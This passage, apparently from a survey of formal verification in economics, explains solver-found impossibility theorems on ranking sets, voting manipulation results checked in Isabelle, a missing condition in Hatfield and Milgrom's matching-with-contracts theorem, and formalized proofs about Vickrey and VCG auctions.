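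Some axioms can stop holding when options are deleted in this way. For example, "there are at least three options" is true of ten options but false if only two remain. Geist and Endriss proved that an axiom still holds after deletion if it uses "there is an option" only for an option in a set already mentioned in the axiom. It can use "for every option" and "for every set" freely. Deleting the option also deletes the set containing it, so the axiom no longer has to hold for that set. This result covers every axiom of this form, whereas Tang and Lin had needed a new lemma for each theorem.

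Geist and Endriss could not express neutrality, the requirement that the names of the options make no difference, so they could not check a known variant of Kannai and Peleg's theorem that uses it. Kerber and colleagues report that Brandt and Geist later encoded a neutrality axiom, but this required exponentially many new variables, which limited the number of options they could test.

### A search through 20 axioms

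Geist and Endriss then tested every combination of 20 axioms from the literature, for up to eight options. They treated completeness and transitivity of the set ranking as separate axioms, so the search could show which theorems needed them. The roughly one million combinations produced more than eight million problems for the solver, which would have taken roughly 100 days at one second each. But adding axioms or options does not remove an existing conflict, so the program could skip most of the problems and finished in about a day.

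Geist and Endriss's search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations of axioms, most of which only added axioms to a smaller inconsistent combination. Discarding these left 84 impossibility theorems. In each, dropping any one axiom or reducing the number of options removes the inconsistency.

The 84 theorems contain fewer than 84 new results. Two were already in the literature, and several others follow directly from one another because some of the axioms imply others. One is just the fact that a person cannot both like and dislike uncertainty. Some of the new results use no form of dominance, whereas every impossibility theorem known to Geist and Endriss had relied on one.

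The search also showed that Kannai and Peleg's theorem needs less than they assumed. Their proof uses independence only when the added option is better than everything in both sets or worse than everything in both. If one adds the axiom that, for any three options, getting the middle one for sure beats "the best or the worst", as a sure silver coin beats "gold or bronze", then dominance and independence conflict once there are four options instead of six, even for incomplete rankings.

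### A characterization that no ranking satisfies

Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert (2000), in *Choice under complete uncertainty*, studied four rules for ranking sets. One of them, the min-max rule, compares the worst options in the two sets and uses the best options to break ties. The paper claimed to characterize this rule, meaning that it listed axioms that the min-max rule satisfies and no other complete and transitive ranking does. The axioms were independence and three conditions on small sets:

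- *Simple dominance*: if x is better than y, then x for certain is better than "x or y", which is better than y for certain.
- *Simple uncertainty aversion*: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then y for certain is better than "x or z".
- *Simple top monotonicity*: if x is better than y and both are better than z, then "x or z" is better than "y or z".

Arlegi (2003), in *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"*, showed that the min-max rule violates one of its own axioms, independence. Adding the same coin to both labels can reverse their order. The rule ranks "silver" above "gold or bronze", because silver is better than bronze, the worst coin in the other box. If tin is added to both labels, the worst coin is tin in both boxes, so the best coin decides, and the rule ranks "gold, bronze or tin" above "silver or tin".

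The paper's characterization of the max-min rule, which compares the best options first, fails in the same way. Arlegi recharacterized both rules, keeping as many of the original axioms as possible.

Geist and Endriss took their 20 axioms from a 2004 survey. Two of the survey's three authors had also written the 2000 paper, and the survey repeated its faulty characterization. *Ranking Sets of Objects* credits Arlegi with first pointing out the error, which was that the four axioms do not characterize the min-max rule. The program's search later showed that no rule satisfies all four axioms when there are four or more options.

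Geist and Endriss wrote out a short proof by hand, which works for the coins as follows:

1. By uncertainty aversion, "silver" is better than "gold or bronze".
2. Add tin to both. By independence, "silver or tin" is at least as good as "gold, bronze or tin".
3. By simple dominance, "bronze or tin" is better than "tin".
4. Add gold to both. By independence, "gold, bronze or tin" is at least as good as "gold or tin".
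5. By top monotonicity, "gold or tin" is better than "silver or tin".

From steps 4 and 5, "gold, bronze or tin" is better than "silver or tin", which contradicts step 2.

The proof uses transitivity but doesn't require that the buyer be able to compare every pair of boxes. Allowing incomplete preferences therefore doesn't avoid this result, although it does avoid the conflict between dominance and independence in Kannai and Peleg's theorem.

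Only half of the published theorem is false, namely the claim that the min-max rule satisfies the axioms. With four or more options, no ranking satisfies them. This makes the other half, that any ranking satisfying the axioms is the min-max ranking, vacuously true in those cases. Authors usually treat the false half as routine because it only requires checking a given rule against each axiom in turn.

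The theorem is true for three options, where the axioms force a single order, the min-max order. From best to worst, it is "gold", "gold or silver", "silver", "gold or bronze" tied with all three, "silver or bronze", and "bronze". Three options is the smallest interesting case, so testing the theorem there would not have revealed the error.

The search also showed a limit on improving Arlegi's repair. His axioms for the min-max rule include uncertainty aversion, top monotonicity and monotone consistency: if A is at least as good as B, then A and B combined are at least as good as B. Adding independence to these three axioms produces a contradiction with four options, even if independence applies only when the new option is worse than everything in both sets. Geist and Endriss found this surprising because the three axioms are consistent on their own.

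### Why a solver's answer needs checking

A bug in a solver can make it report a contradiction where there is none. Some solvers record their proofs in a file that a separate program can check. For up to seven options, Geist and Endriss used zChaff, which can produce such a file. For eight options they switched to a faster solver that could not, so five of the 84 theorems lack this external check.

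A mistake in the program that writes the clauses is harder to catch, because the solver will then correctly solve the wrong problem. Suppose a programmer accidentally makes independence preserve strict preference, so that a better box stays strictly better after both gain the same coin. Three coins are now enough for a contradiction. "Gold" is better than "gold or silver", so after adding bronze to both, "gold or bronze" is better than "gold, silver or bronze". But "silver or bronze" is better than "bronze", so after adding gold to both, "gold, silver or bronze" is better than "gold or bronze". The solver would report an impossibility, and it would be a real one, but for a stronger axiom than the programmer intended. (Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik published this result in 1984 for the stronger axiom.)

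Extending a result from small cases to large ones can also introduce errors, since people usually prove this step on paper. All 84 theorems depend on the same handwritten argument about deleting options.

A reader can check a short proof like the one about coins without trusting the solver or the encoding, which removes these worries. Geist and Endriss wrote such proofs for every theorem they discussed in detail, and found it much easier once they knew which axioms conflicted and how many options they needed. In voting, the proofs are often too long to check by hand, so researchers have used Isabelle.

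### Voting with ties, checked in Isabelle

In *Voting with Ties*, Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) studied voting rules that can return several tied winners. Whether a voter gains by lying depends on how the voter compares sets of winners, so the problem of ranking sets comes up again.

Suppose Ann likes tea best and is indifferent between coffee and juice, while Bob likes coffee and juice equally and puts tea last. A drink is *Pareto-optimal* if no other drink is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. All three drinks are Pareto-optimal, so a rule that returns every such drink returns all three. If Ann pretends to prefer coffee to juice, the rule returns only tea and coffee, because coffee now appears better than juice for her and no worse for Bob. If a fair lottery breaks the tie, her lie raises the chance of tea from a third to a half. But if she knows nothing about how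 ties are broken, she can't be sure that lying helps, since tea might have won from all three drinks and coffee might win from the two. The rule is strategyproof when voters know nothing about how ties are broken, but they can manipulate it when they know the tie-break is a fair lottery.

Brandt and his coauthors proved that this weakness is general. When ties are broken by a fair lottery, or by a chairman whose preferences the voters do not know, every rule that treats voters alike and returns only Pareto-optimal winners can be manipulated. The proof reduces to the case of three voters and three alternatives. Even this case has 455 profiles, ignoring which voter holds which ranking, and about 3.3 × 10³⁸⁴ possible rules.

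After the solver reported a contradiction, Brandt and colleagues extracted a set of conflicting clauses in which removing any one would end the conflict, and translated it into an ordinary proof. Despite their efforts to simplify it, the proof of the main result uses 21 profiles. They also showed that any proof of this kind needs at least 19, which they took as evidence that nobody would have been likely to find the proof without a computer.

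They then checked the proof in Isabelle, so no one has to verify the program that generated it. A person has to read only the formal statement and its definitions.

### Randomized voting

A voting rule can also use a lottery, assigning each alternative a probability of winning. Felix Brandl, Felix Brandt, Manuel Eberl and Christian Geist showed in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no such rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike is both efficient and strategyproof. A rule is efficient if no other lottery is at least as good as its outcome for every voter and better for at least one. It is strategyproof if no voter can misreport their ranking and raise their expected utility under every utility function that fits their true ranking. This is a weak form of strategyproofness,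 which makes the impossibility result stronger.

Probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so the team used an SMT solver, which can reason about inequalities between numbers as well as yes-or-no variables. The written-out proof moves from profile to profile in many small steps until the probabilities contradict each other. In profile 39, for example, efficiency requires that b or c have probability 0. If c has probability 0, a comparison with profile 29 shows that d has probability at most 1/2, and the reverse comparison then shows that b has probability 0. So b has probability 0 in either case.

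No step is difficult, but a person checking so many of them could easily misread an index or an inequality. Isabelle confirmed the theorem.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) is a solver-based study of voting rules that return a ranking of the alternatives, as in Arrow's theorem. It shows that no such rule can be unanimous and strategyproof and also treat voters alike if there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. The restrictions on the number of voters probably come from the step that extends a small case to larger ones. Replacing each voter with the same number of identical copies extends a contradiction for two voters to four, six or eight voters, but not to five.

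### Voting theorems that counterexamples refuted

Some published claims in voting theory have also turned out to be false, but the documented refutations do not come from solvers. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) lists three claims refuted by counterexamples: Arrow's original statement of his theorem, Routley's generalization to infinite populations, and Nick Baigent's variation, which uses a weaker independence condition and fails when there are three candidates.

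Holliday and colleagues do not say that a solver found any of these counterexamples. A solver could not have searched directly for the counterexample to Routley's claim, because that counterexample needs infinitely many voters. Baigent's theorem suits such a search better, because a SAT solver can return a counterexample with three candidates and a few voters if the constraints can all hold.

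## Matching with contracts: a condition missing from the theorem

In 2012 Orhan Aygün and Tayfun Sönmez reported a fault similar to the one Arlegi found in the min-max characterization, but in a much better-known result, an existence theorem about matching doctors with hospitals. The theorem needs a condition that the original paper did not state. A later formalization in Isabelle confirmed this and exposed a smaller problem in the same paper.

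### Stable matching and deferred acceptance

A doctor can work at a hospital only if each chooses the other. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the standard model of such markets in 1962. In its simplest version, each hospital has one post, and doctors and hospitals rank each other without ties. A matching is *stable* if nobody would rather be alone than keep their partner, and no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have now.

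Gale and Shapley's *deferred acceptance* algorithm always finds a stable matching:

1. Each doctor without a post applies to her favourite hospital among those that have not rejected her.
2. Each hospital holds the best application it has and rejects the others. It does not commit itself yet.
3. These two steps repeat until every doctor either has a hospital holding her application or has no acceptable hospital left.

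Suppose Ann ends up at one hospital but prefers another. She must have applied to the preferred hospital first, and it rejected her for a doctor it liked better. Hospitals only replace an application with a better one, so that hospital still prefers the doctor it ends up with to Ann.

Several people have checked this algorithm with proof assistants. Nipkow (2024) refined it into a linear-time program in *Gale-Shapley Verified*, and Hwa (2024) reported a Lean version in *Gale-Shapley algorithm formalization*. The problem arose in a more general model, where a hospital hires several doctors and its choices need not come from a simple ranking.

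### Hospitals that choose among contracts

*Matching with Contracts* (Hatfield and Milgrom, 2005) presents a model in which each contract is between one doctor and one hospital and can also specify terms such as a salary. College admissions, labour markets with wages and some auctions are special cases. A doctor signs at most one contract and ranks the possible ones without ties. A hospital can sign many contracts, but at most one with each doctor. Its *choice function* C specifies the subset C(Y) that it would sign from any set Y of contracts on offer.

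A set S of signed contracts is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Nobody wants to drop a contract. Each doctor and each hospital, offered S, would choose all of their own contracts in it.
- No hospital can arrange something better with willing doctors. That is, there is no other set T that the hospital would choose from S and T combined, and in which every doctor gets the contract she would choose from S and T combined.

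Stable sets do not always exist. A hospital might want a surgeon only if it can also get an anaesthetist, for example, and such demands can make every outcome unstable. Hatfield and Milgrom therefore assumed that contracts are *substitutes*: a contract that the hospital rejects stays rejected when more contracts become available. In symbols, for any set Y and any contracts x and z,

if z ∉ C(Y ∪ {z}), then z ∉ C(Y ∪ {x, z}).

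Contracts are not substitutes for the hospital in the example, because it rejects the surgeon when only she is available but accepts her once the anaesthetist is available too. Hatfield and Milgrom claimed that a stable set always exists if contracts are substitutes for every hospital.

Their argument uses two overlapping sets of contracts, D for those open to the doctors and H for those open to the hospitals. The sets must fit together as follows:

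- D contains every contract except those that the hospitals reject from H.
- H contains every contract except those that the doctors reject from D.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any such pair, the contracts in both D and H form a stable set, and that every stable set arises in this way. To find a pair, one can start with every contract in D and none in H, then update the two sets in turn. The doctors' offers then accumulate in H, as in deferred acceptance. If contracts are substitutes, hospitals never take back a rejection when H grows, so D can only shrink and H can only grow. With finitely many contracts, the process must end at such a pair.

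### A rejected contract that changes the choice

Suppose a single hospital can sign contract x with Ann or contract y with Bob, and both doctors want the job. The hospital chooses x if only x is on offer and y if only y is on offer, but it chooses neither if both are, perhaps because its hiring committee deadlocks.

Contracts are substitutes here because the hospital rejects a contract only when both are on offer, and there is no larger set from which it could accept a contract it had rejected. Ann and Bob both offer their contracts, the hospital rejects both, and neither doctor has another to propose, so the algorithm ends with nobody hired. This outcome is not stable, because the hospital and Ann would both rather sign x.

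Aygün and Sönmez named the missing condition the *irrelevance of rejected contracts*. Removing a contract that the hospital did not choose must not change what it chooses:

if z ∉ C(Y ∪ {z}), then C(Y) = C(Y ∪ {z}).

The deadlocked hospital violates this condition. It does not choose y from {x, y}, but removing y changes its choice from nothing to x.

The proof needs the condition to show that the final outcome is stable. With one hospital, H is the set of all offers the hospital has received, and S is the set it chose from H. Suppose some doctors would rather have the contracts in another set T. Doctors make their best offers first, so H already contains T, and the hospital still chose S. The proof must show that the hospital would also choose S if only the contracts in S and T were on offer, which means removing the other offers from H. The hospital rejected all of those, so removing them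 doesn't change its choice if rejected contracts are irrelevant, but it might if they aren't.

This example has two stable outcomes. If the hospital signs x alone, Bob cannot disturb the arrangement, because the hospital would not choose y when x is also on offer. Signing y alone is stable for the same reason. But Theorem 1 fails in both directions. The only pair that fits has nothing in D and both contracts in H, and their intersection, the empty set, is not stable. Neither of the two stable sets comes from any pair.

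The existence claim itself fails in an example by Aygün and Sönmez, which appears in Aygün (2014), *Three Essays on Matching with Contracts*. It needs only one more contract. Say that Ann can work days or nights and prefers days, while Bob has one contract, which he wants. The hospital chooses as follows:

| Contracts on offer | The hospital chooses |
|---|---|
| any one contract | that contract |
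| Ann days, Ann nights | Ann days |
| Ann days, Bob | Bob |
| Ann nights, Bob | Ann nights |
| all three | nothing |

No stable set of contracts exists in this example. If the hospital has signed Ann for days, it would rather have Bob, and Bob is willing. If it has signed Bob, it would rather have Ann for nights, and Ann prefers nights to no job. If it has signed Ann for nights, the hospital and Ann would both rather switch to days. Hiring both doctors is not stable, because the hospital would drop one of them. If it hires nobody, the hospital and Ann would both rather sign for days.

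The contracts are still substitutes. The hospital rejects each of the three when choosing between it and a particular one of the others, so the substitutes condition requires the hospital to reject every contract when all three are available. The irrelevance condition would rule out this example, because a hospital that chooses nothing from the three contracts would also have to choose nothing when offered any one of them alone.

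### Why the condition was easy to miss

Economists usually think of a choice as the best available option in some fixed ranking. If a hospital ranks all sets of contracts without ties and always takes the highest-ranked set it can get, rejected contracts are irrelevant, meaning that removing one does not change the hospital's choice. Suppose the best set it can form from Y and z does not include z. The hospital can also form that set from Y alone, and removing z adds no new options, so that set is still the best.

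No such ranking fits the deadlocked hospital, because the hospital would have to rank x both above and below signing nothing. It signs x when only x is on offer, but signs nothing when y is on offer too.

Aygün writes that Hatfield and Milgrom required the doctors' preferences to be free of ties but not the hospitals'. If a hospital ranks several sets equally, "the best set" does not identify one choice, although the analysis assumes it does. A hospital that is indifferent among all sets could choose anything from any set, including the choices in the table above. The error therefore began with a loose definition. The existence theorem is true as printed if hospitals have strict rankings, but false if choice functions are taken as given, because it then needs an assumption that is not stated.

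One could repair the theorem by either stating the irrelevance condition explicitly or requiring hospitals to have strict rankings. In their 2012 working paper, Aygün and Sönmez preferred the first repair as cleaner because it shows what the proofs use. The two repairs cover the same cases for this theorem. Aygün proves that if contracts are substitutes and rejected contracts are irrelevant, the hospital's choices also satisfy a consistency condition that guarantees they come from a strict ranking.

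People working on closely related problems had already written down the irrelevance condition that Hatfield and Milgrom's theorem lacked. Charles Blair had used it in a 1988 paper on matching, and later authors had called it "consistency". Together with the substitutes condition, it is equivalent to path independence, which Charles Plott introduced into social choice theory in 1973.

### What survived

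In *Matching with Contracts*, a two-page comment in the journal that had published the original paper, Aygün and Sönmez (2013) reported that several of Hatfield and Milgrom's results fail without the condition. All of them hold once it is added.

Some results did not need the repair because they already assumed the *law of aggregate demand*, under which a hospital offered additional contracts signs at least as many as before. This law and the substitutes condition together imply that rejected contracts are irrelevant. Aygün's proof supposes that the hospital does not choose z from Y ∪ {z}. By the substitutes condition, everything it does choose from that set it also chooses from Y. By the law of aggregate demand, it cannot choose more contracts from Y than from the larger set, so the two choices are the same. The deadlocked hospital violates the law of aggregate demand, since it signs one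 contract when offered one and none when offered two.

One of the safe results is Hatfield and Milgrom's theorem that doctors cannot gain by misreporting their preferences in the algorithm where doctors make the offers. The theorem assumes both the substitutes condition and the law of aggregate demand.

The omission is more serious in a 2010 paper by Hatfield and Fuhito Kojima, which replaced the substitutes condition with weaker ones. *The Importance of Irrelevance of Rejected Contracts in Matching*, a companion working paper by Aygün and Sönmez, shows that all but one of the 2010 paper's theorems fail without the irrelevance condition. The law of aggregate demand does not help there. One of the weaker conditions, *unilateral substitutes*, applies only when a doctor offers a single contract. If the hospital rejects that contract, it must keep rejecting it when other contracts arrive.

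The 2010 paper used the cumulative offer algorithm. *Equivalent Choice Functions and Stable Mechanisms* (2018) explains that this algorithm defers rejections as well as acceptances, so in each round the choosing side can reconsider every offer it has received. In a counterexample by Aygün and Sönmez, Ann has three contracts and Bob has two. Once the hospital has received all five offers, it chooses Ann's first contract and Bob's second. But if only those two contracts are on offer, it chooses Bob's alone, so it would drop Ann. No other outcome is stable either, even though the example satisfies both unilateral substitutes and the law of aggregate demand.

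Sönmez and Switzer relied on unilateral substitutes, one of the weaker conditions, when they designed a way to assign West Point cadets to branches of the US Army. Their theorem holds because the choice functions, which encode Army priorities, satisfy the irrelevance condition. Aygün writes that choice functions in practical applications almost always do. The missing condition therefore affected theorems and the papers that built on them much more than working systems.

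### Gammie's formalization

Peter Gammie, who had earlier formalized Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem, turned to this literature because non-specialists found it hard to navigate. He published his Isabelle file in October 2016, four years after the working papers. The current release, Gammie (2025), *Stable Matching*, covers most of Hatfield and Milgrom's theorems and much of the 2010 paper.

Gammie took the hospitals' choice functions as given. Without the irrelevance condition, he could prove several facts about the pairs in Theorem 1, such as that no doctor ends up with two contracts, but not that the resulting set is stable. The file still contains the two lemmas he needed, each followed by `oops`, the Isabelle command for abandoning a proof. Another counterexample by Aygün and Sönmez follows them. It has one hospital, two doctors and four contracts, and two stable sets exist, neither of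 which comes from a pair.

The formal versions show which conditions each result uses:

| Result in the 2005 paper | Conditions on hospitals in Gammie's version |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1: stable sets correspond to pairs | irrelevance |
| Theorem 4: one stable set is best for every doctor | substitutes, irrelevance |
| Theorem 6: when a doctor retires, the other doctors end up no worse off | substitutes, irrelevance |
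| Theorem 8: each hospital signs equally many contracts in every stable set | substitutes, aggregate demand |
| Theorem 11: a doctor cannot gain by misreporting | substitutes, aggregate demand |
| Theorem 15: the cumulative offer algorithm matches the original one | substitutes |
| Theorem 16: with a single hospital, the cumulative offer algorithm ends in a stable set | irrelevance |

The first row separates two roles that the original proof did not distinguish. The substitutes condition guarantees that a pair exists, and irrelevance guarantees that a pair gives a stable set. Gammie's commentary introduces the proof that every stable set comes from a pair by assuming both conditions, but the formal theorem assumes only irrelevance.

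Gammie credits Aygün and Sönmez with both the counterexample and the repair, and he knew of them when he wrote the file, so Isabelle did not discover the missing condition. The abandoned lemmas suggest that someone who had not read their papers would have got stuck at the same point. But this depends on how hospitals are represented. If Gammie had given each hospital a strict ranking of sets, the irrelevance condition would have been provable, and Isabelle would have accepted Theorem 1 with no extra assumption. The file would then have confirmed the theorem under one reading of the paper without showing that it is false under the other.

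Economists had also refuted Theorem 5 before Gammie reached it. According to that theorem, if contracts are not substitutes for some hospital, one can choose preferences for the doctors and a second hospital so that no stable set exists. Hatfield and Kojima showed in 2008 that this is not always possible. Their result prompted the search for weaker conditions that led to their 2010 paper. Gammie's file records that the theorem is false but does not formalize the counterexample.

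Hatfield and Milgrom used Theorem 9 to show that if the law of aggregate demand fails, a hospital may sign different numbers of contracts in different stable sets. Gammie wrote that the printed proof did not seem to justify the theorem as stated, partly because it uses contracts that need not exist. These doubts seem to be his own. Rather than repair the proof, he used Nitpick, an Isabelle tool that searches small cases for counterexamples, to find an example with three contracts that shows the numbers can differ.

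In that example, Ann can again work days or nights and prefers days, and Bob has one contract. The hospital most wants Ann on nights, and if it can get her on those terms, it hires nobody else. Otherwise it hires every available doctor. One stable set contains only Ann's night contract, because the hospital won't let her switch to days. The other contains Ann's day contract and Bob's, because Ann won't switch to nights. The hospital therefore hires one doctor in the first stable set and two in the second.

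This example serves the theorem's purpose but doesn't prove its full statement, so Gammie's file leaves open whether Theorem 9 is true as printed. If it is, the printed proof has a gap. If the theorem holds only when some of the contracts it mentions exist, their existence is another hidden assumption.

Other changes were routine. One theorem in the 2010 paper concerns the whole history of offers, which Gammie's definitions do not record, so he proved a version about consecutive rounds. He also found that two common definitions of substitutes are equivalent only under a finiteness condition. One definition adds a single contract at a time, as in the formula above, while the other allows any larger set. Adding contracts one at a time reaches a larger set only if that set has finitely many additional contracts. The matching model has finitely many contracts, so the difference does not affect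 its theorems.

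## Auctions: ties, single bidders and incomplete definitions

In 2013, a group of computer scientists and an economist formalized the best-known theorem about auctions. It held up better than Hatfield and Milgrom's theorem about contracts. The group found no counterexample, but they had to complete both the theorem's definitions and its proof.

### Vickrey's theorem

In a *second-price auction*, each bidder submits a sealed bid for a single good. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the losers pay nothing. The winner's payoff is their value for the good minus the price, and a loser's payoff is 0. William Vickrey proved in 1961 that bidding one's true value is *weakly dominant*, meaning that no other bid gives a higher payoff, whatever the others bid, so the auction is strategyproof. If everyone bids truthfully, it is also *efficient*, because the good goes to whoever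 values it most.

Suppose the good is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Bob and 4 to Carol, and they bid these amounts. Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If she bids 8 instead, she still pays 7, because her bid doesn't affect the price. If she bids 6, Bob wins and she gains nothing. If Bob bids 12, he wins but pays 10 for something worth 7 to him.

For the general proof, let v be a bidder's value and m the highest bid among the others. A winning bidder pays m regardless of their own bid, so the bidder wants to win if v > m and to lose if v < m. Bidding v achieves both. If v = m, winning and losing both give a payoff of 0.

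### Ties

The group took the theorem from Maskin's *The Unity of Auction Theory* (2004), a review of a textbook by Paul Milgrom. Maskin states the theorem in two sentences, proves it in six, and warns that he will not match Milgrom's rigor. He allows the seller to break ties randomly, but his proof overlooks ties.

Maskin claims in his proof that bidding below one's value changes the outcome only if the highest other bid lies strictly between the bid and the value. Kerber and colleagues objected that he gives no argument for this. The claim is also slightly wrong, because it does not cover ties. If Ann values the good at 10 but bids 7, the same as Bob, she may lose a good that she would have won for 7 by bidding 10, even though Bob's bid is not strictly between 7 and 10. The theorem still holds because the tie can only hurt Ann. This gap in the proof is about as small as the one in Geanakoplos's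 first proof.

The repaired proof appears in Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013), *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*. Their first attempt had nine cases, depending on how the bids compared, and was tedious to formalize in Isabelle. They then rearranged it into four cases, depending on who wins:

1. The truthful bid and the other bid both win. The price is m either way, so the payoff is the same.
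2. The truthful bid wins and the other bid loses. The truthful payoff is v − m, which is at least 0, and the other payoff is 0.
3. The truthful bid loses and the other bid wins. Since the truthful bid lost, m is at least v, so winning gives a payoff of at most 0.
4. Both bids lose, and the payoff is 0 either way.

Ties need no case of their own here, because a tied bidder either wins or loses like anyone else.

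### One bidder, and other cases without an answer

An auction with only one bidder has no second-highest bid. Lange and colleagues write that the standard literature largely overlooks this case. To formalize it in a proof assistant, they had to choose between defining the highest of no bids as 0 and requiring at least two bidders, and their Isabelle theorem requires two.

Vickrey's theorem does not depend on that choice. If Ann is the only bidder and pays 0, she wins for free whatever she bids, so bidding truthfully is as good as any other bid. The problem is that the definition of the auction leaves the price for a single bidder unspecified, and adding an assumption is only one way to fix it.

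Maskin numbers the buyers from 1 to n, which rules out infinitely many bidders, a case in which there might be no highest bid.

Lange and colleagues also found that, on paper, it isn't obvious that exactly one bidder wins or that the bids determine the outcome. If ties are broken randomly and Ann and Bob both bid 7, either may win, so the bids don't determine the outcome. The Isabelle version therefore treats an auction as a relation that can link the same bids to several outcomes. It proves that every outcome of a truthful bid is at least as good for the bidder as every outcome of any other bid, so the theorem holds however the seller breaks ties. But a relation can also link some bids to no outcome, which makes any claim about all the outcomes of those bids trivially true, so someone must prove separately that an outcome always exists.

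Maskin's definition of "efficient" was ambiguous too. He calls an auction efficient if the bidder with the highest value wins "in equilibrium", and adds that readers need not worry yet about which concept of equilibrium he means. But suppose Carol bids 20, and Ann and Bob bid 0. Carol wins for free. Ann and Bob could only win by paying 20, so nobody can gain by changing their own bid. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the good goes to the person who values it least. The second-price auction is efficient in the equilibrium where everyone bids truthfully, which Maskin's proof uses, but not in every Nash equilibrium. Lange and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by leaving equilibrium out of the definition of efficiency.

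### The same theorem in four provers

This work was part of ForMaRE, the project to bring proof assistants into economics. To find out which program would suit auction designers, the group formalized the theorem in Isabelle, Mizar, Theorema and CASL, a specification language that they connected to automatic provers. They finished the proof in all but Theorema, whose developers were rewriting it and had not yet added all its rules of inference. Isabelle and Mizar checked their proofs in a few seconds, while the automatic provers took about an hour.

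None of the provers revealed a fault in the theorem, but the comparison showed how translating it into a formal language could introduce one. In CASL, an author can declare the variables i and j once for a whole block of axioms. If the author then pastes an expression containing j into an axiom about i, the axiom's meaning changes but the program reports no error.

Kerber and colleagues report that Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos had already checked truthful bidding in 2009 with a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach. To keep the number of states finite, the three recorded only whether each bid was above, equal to or below a bidder's value. The check took a quarter of a second, but they had to prove by hand that this simplification was sound.

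### Why the payments cannot cancel out

The one-bidder case does affect another theorem in Maskin's review. Suppose three housemates auction a spare room among themselves and want the money to stay in the house. They can adjust each person's payment up or down by an amount that depends only on the others' bids. Nobody can influence their own adjustment, so truthful bidding remains weakly dominant. According to the theorem, no such adjustments make the payments sum to zero for all possible bids.

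Maskin proves this for two bidders, "for convenience", but it is also true for three. Suppose each bid is 0 or 1, which gives eight possible lists of bids. If the payments always summed to zero, then the total payments for the lists with an even number of 1s, minus the total for the lists with an odd number, would also be zero. The adjustments cancel in this difference, because changing only one bidder's bid moves a list from one group to the other and leaves that bidder's adjustment the same. Only the second-highest bids remain, and these are 1 in the three lists with two 1s and in the one list with three, and 0 in the rest, so the difference is 3 − 1 = 2.

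With one bidder the theorem is false if a lone bidder pays 0, since the payments then sum to zero without any adjustment. The theorem therefore has a hidden assumption that there are at least two bidders, though few readers would imagine an auction with fewer. *Budget Imbalance Criteria for Auctions* (2014), also from ForMaRE, gives a new proof, checked in Isabelle, that covers a wide class of auctions, whereas earlier proofs relied on the particular formula for Vickrey payments. The new proof constructs a finite set of bids on which the sum of the payments must vary.

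### Selling several goods at once

The group's next target was the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several goods. Bidders can bid on any combination of goods, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total of accepted bids. Each bidder then pays for the harm that their presence does to the others:

price = (highest total the others could reach without this bidder) − (total the others reach in the chosen allocation)

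With a single good, this is the second-price rule.

*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two goods, A and B. Ann bids 2 for the pair, while Bob and Carol each bid 2 for either good on its own. The highest total is 4, with Bob and Carol getting one good each. Without Bob, the highest total for Ann and Carol would be 2. With Bob, their total is still 2, from Carol's bid. Bob pays the difference, 2 − 2 = 0. Carol also pays 0 by the same calculation, so the seller earns nothing even though Ann offered 2.

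The total is the same whether Bob gets A and Carol gets B or the other way round, so the seller needs a rule for ties. In the prose version, the seller draws a random number for each bidder and each bundle of goods, and picks the tied allocation whose numbers have the largest sum. Unless something excludes a second tie, two sums could be equal and the rule would not select a single allocation. The formal version has to make the tie-break a function, which returns one allocation by definition.

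The prose also contains a slip about which allocations are possible. Under the printed formula, two bidders' shares have no good in common if and only if the bidders are different. Read literally, this means that a bidder's share must overlap with itself, so every bidder must receive at least one good. But Ann receives nothing in the example, and the Isabelle definition correctly allows this.

Caminati and colleagues called the auction "soundly specified" if it met three conditions:

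- Every valid set of bids has an outcome.
- In every outcome, the seller sells no good twice, sells only goods that are available, and charges no negative prices.
- No set of bids has more than one outcome.

The prices cannot be negative. If a bidder stayed away, the others could still keep their current goods, so the first total in the price formula is at least as large as the second. The group also proved existence for the single-good auction and used that result to prove Vickrey's theorem for that auction.

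An auction can be sound in this sense without making truthful bidding the best strategy. A single-good auction in which the highest bidder pays their own bid would meet all three conditions, given a rule for ties. But a bidder who won with a truthful bid would gain nothing, and could do better with a lower bid that still won.

The group's second aim was to produce a program that runs the auction correctly. A textbook definition such as "the allocation with the highest total" doesn't specify how to find that allocation. The group therefore wrote a second definition as an algorithm, from which Isabelle could generate code, and set out to prove that the two definitions agreed. That proof was unfinished in the 2013 paper, but Kerber and colleagues report that the group had completed it by 2015. In *Vickrey Clarke Groves*, an entry in Isabelle's proof archive, the guarantees about goods and prices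 also cover the generated Scala code, but not any user interface added to it.

Caminati and colleagues had not expected to find mistakes, because they knew of no well-known errors in the theorems of auction theory. They chose VCG because it was familiar. They wrote that the highest-profile failures of real auctions often occur in the interaction between an auction and its economic environment. In one sale of two licences, the seller set the minimum price of the second at the price paid for the first. This let a bidder win the first with a bid so high that only a monopolist could afford the second, which a correct proof about the bidding rules would not have prevented.

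### Search advertising and VCG in Rocq

Jouvelot and Gallego Arias were writing a VCG auction for a blockchain and needed to be sure it was correct. *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design* (2022) describes their Rocq library, mech.v, which contains proofs that the second-price auction and three versions of VCG are truthful, and counterexamples showing that two other auctions are not.

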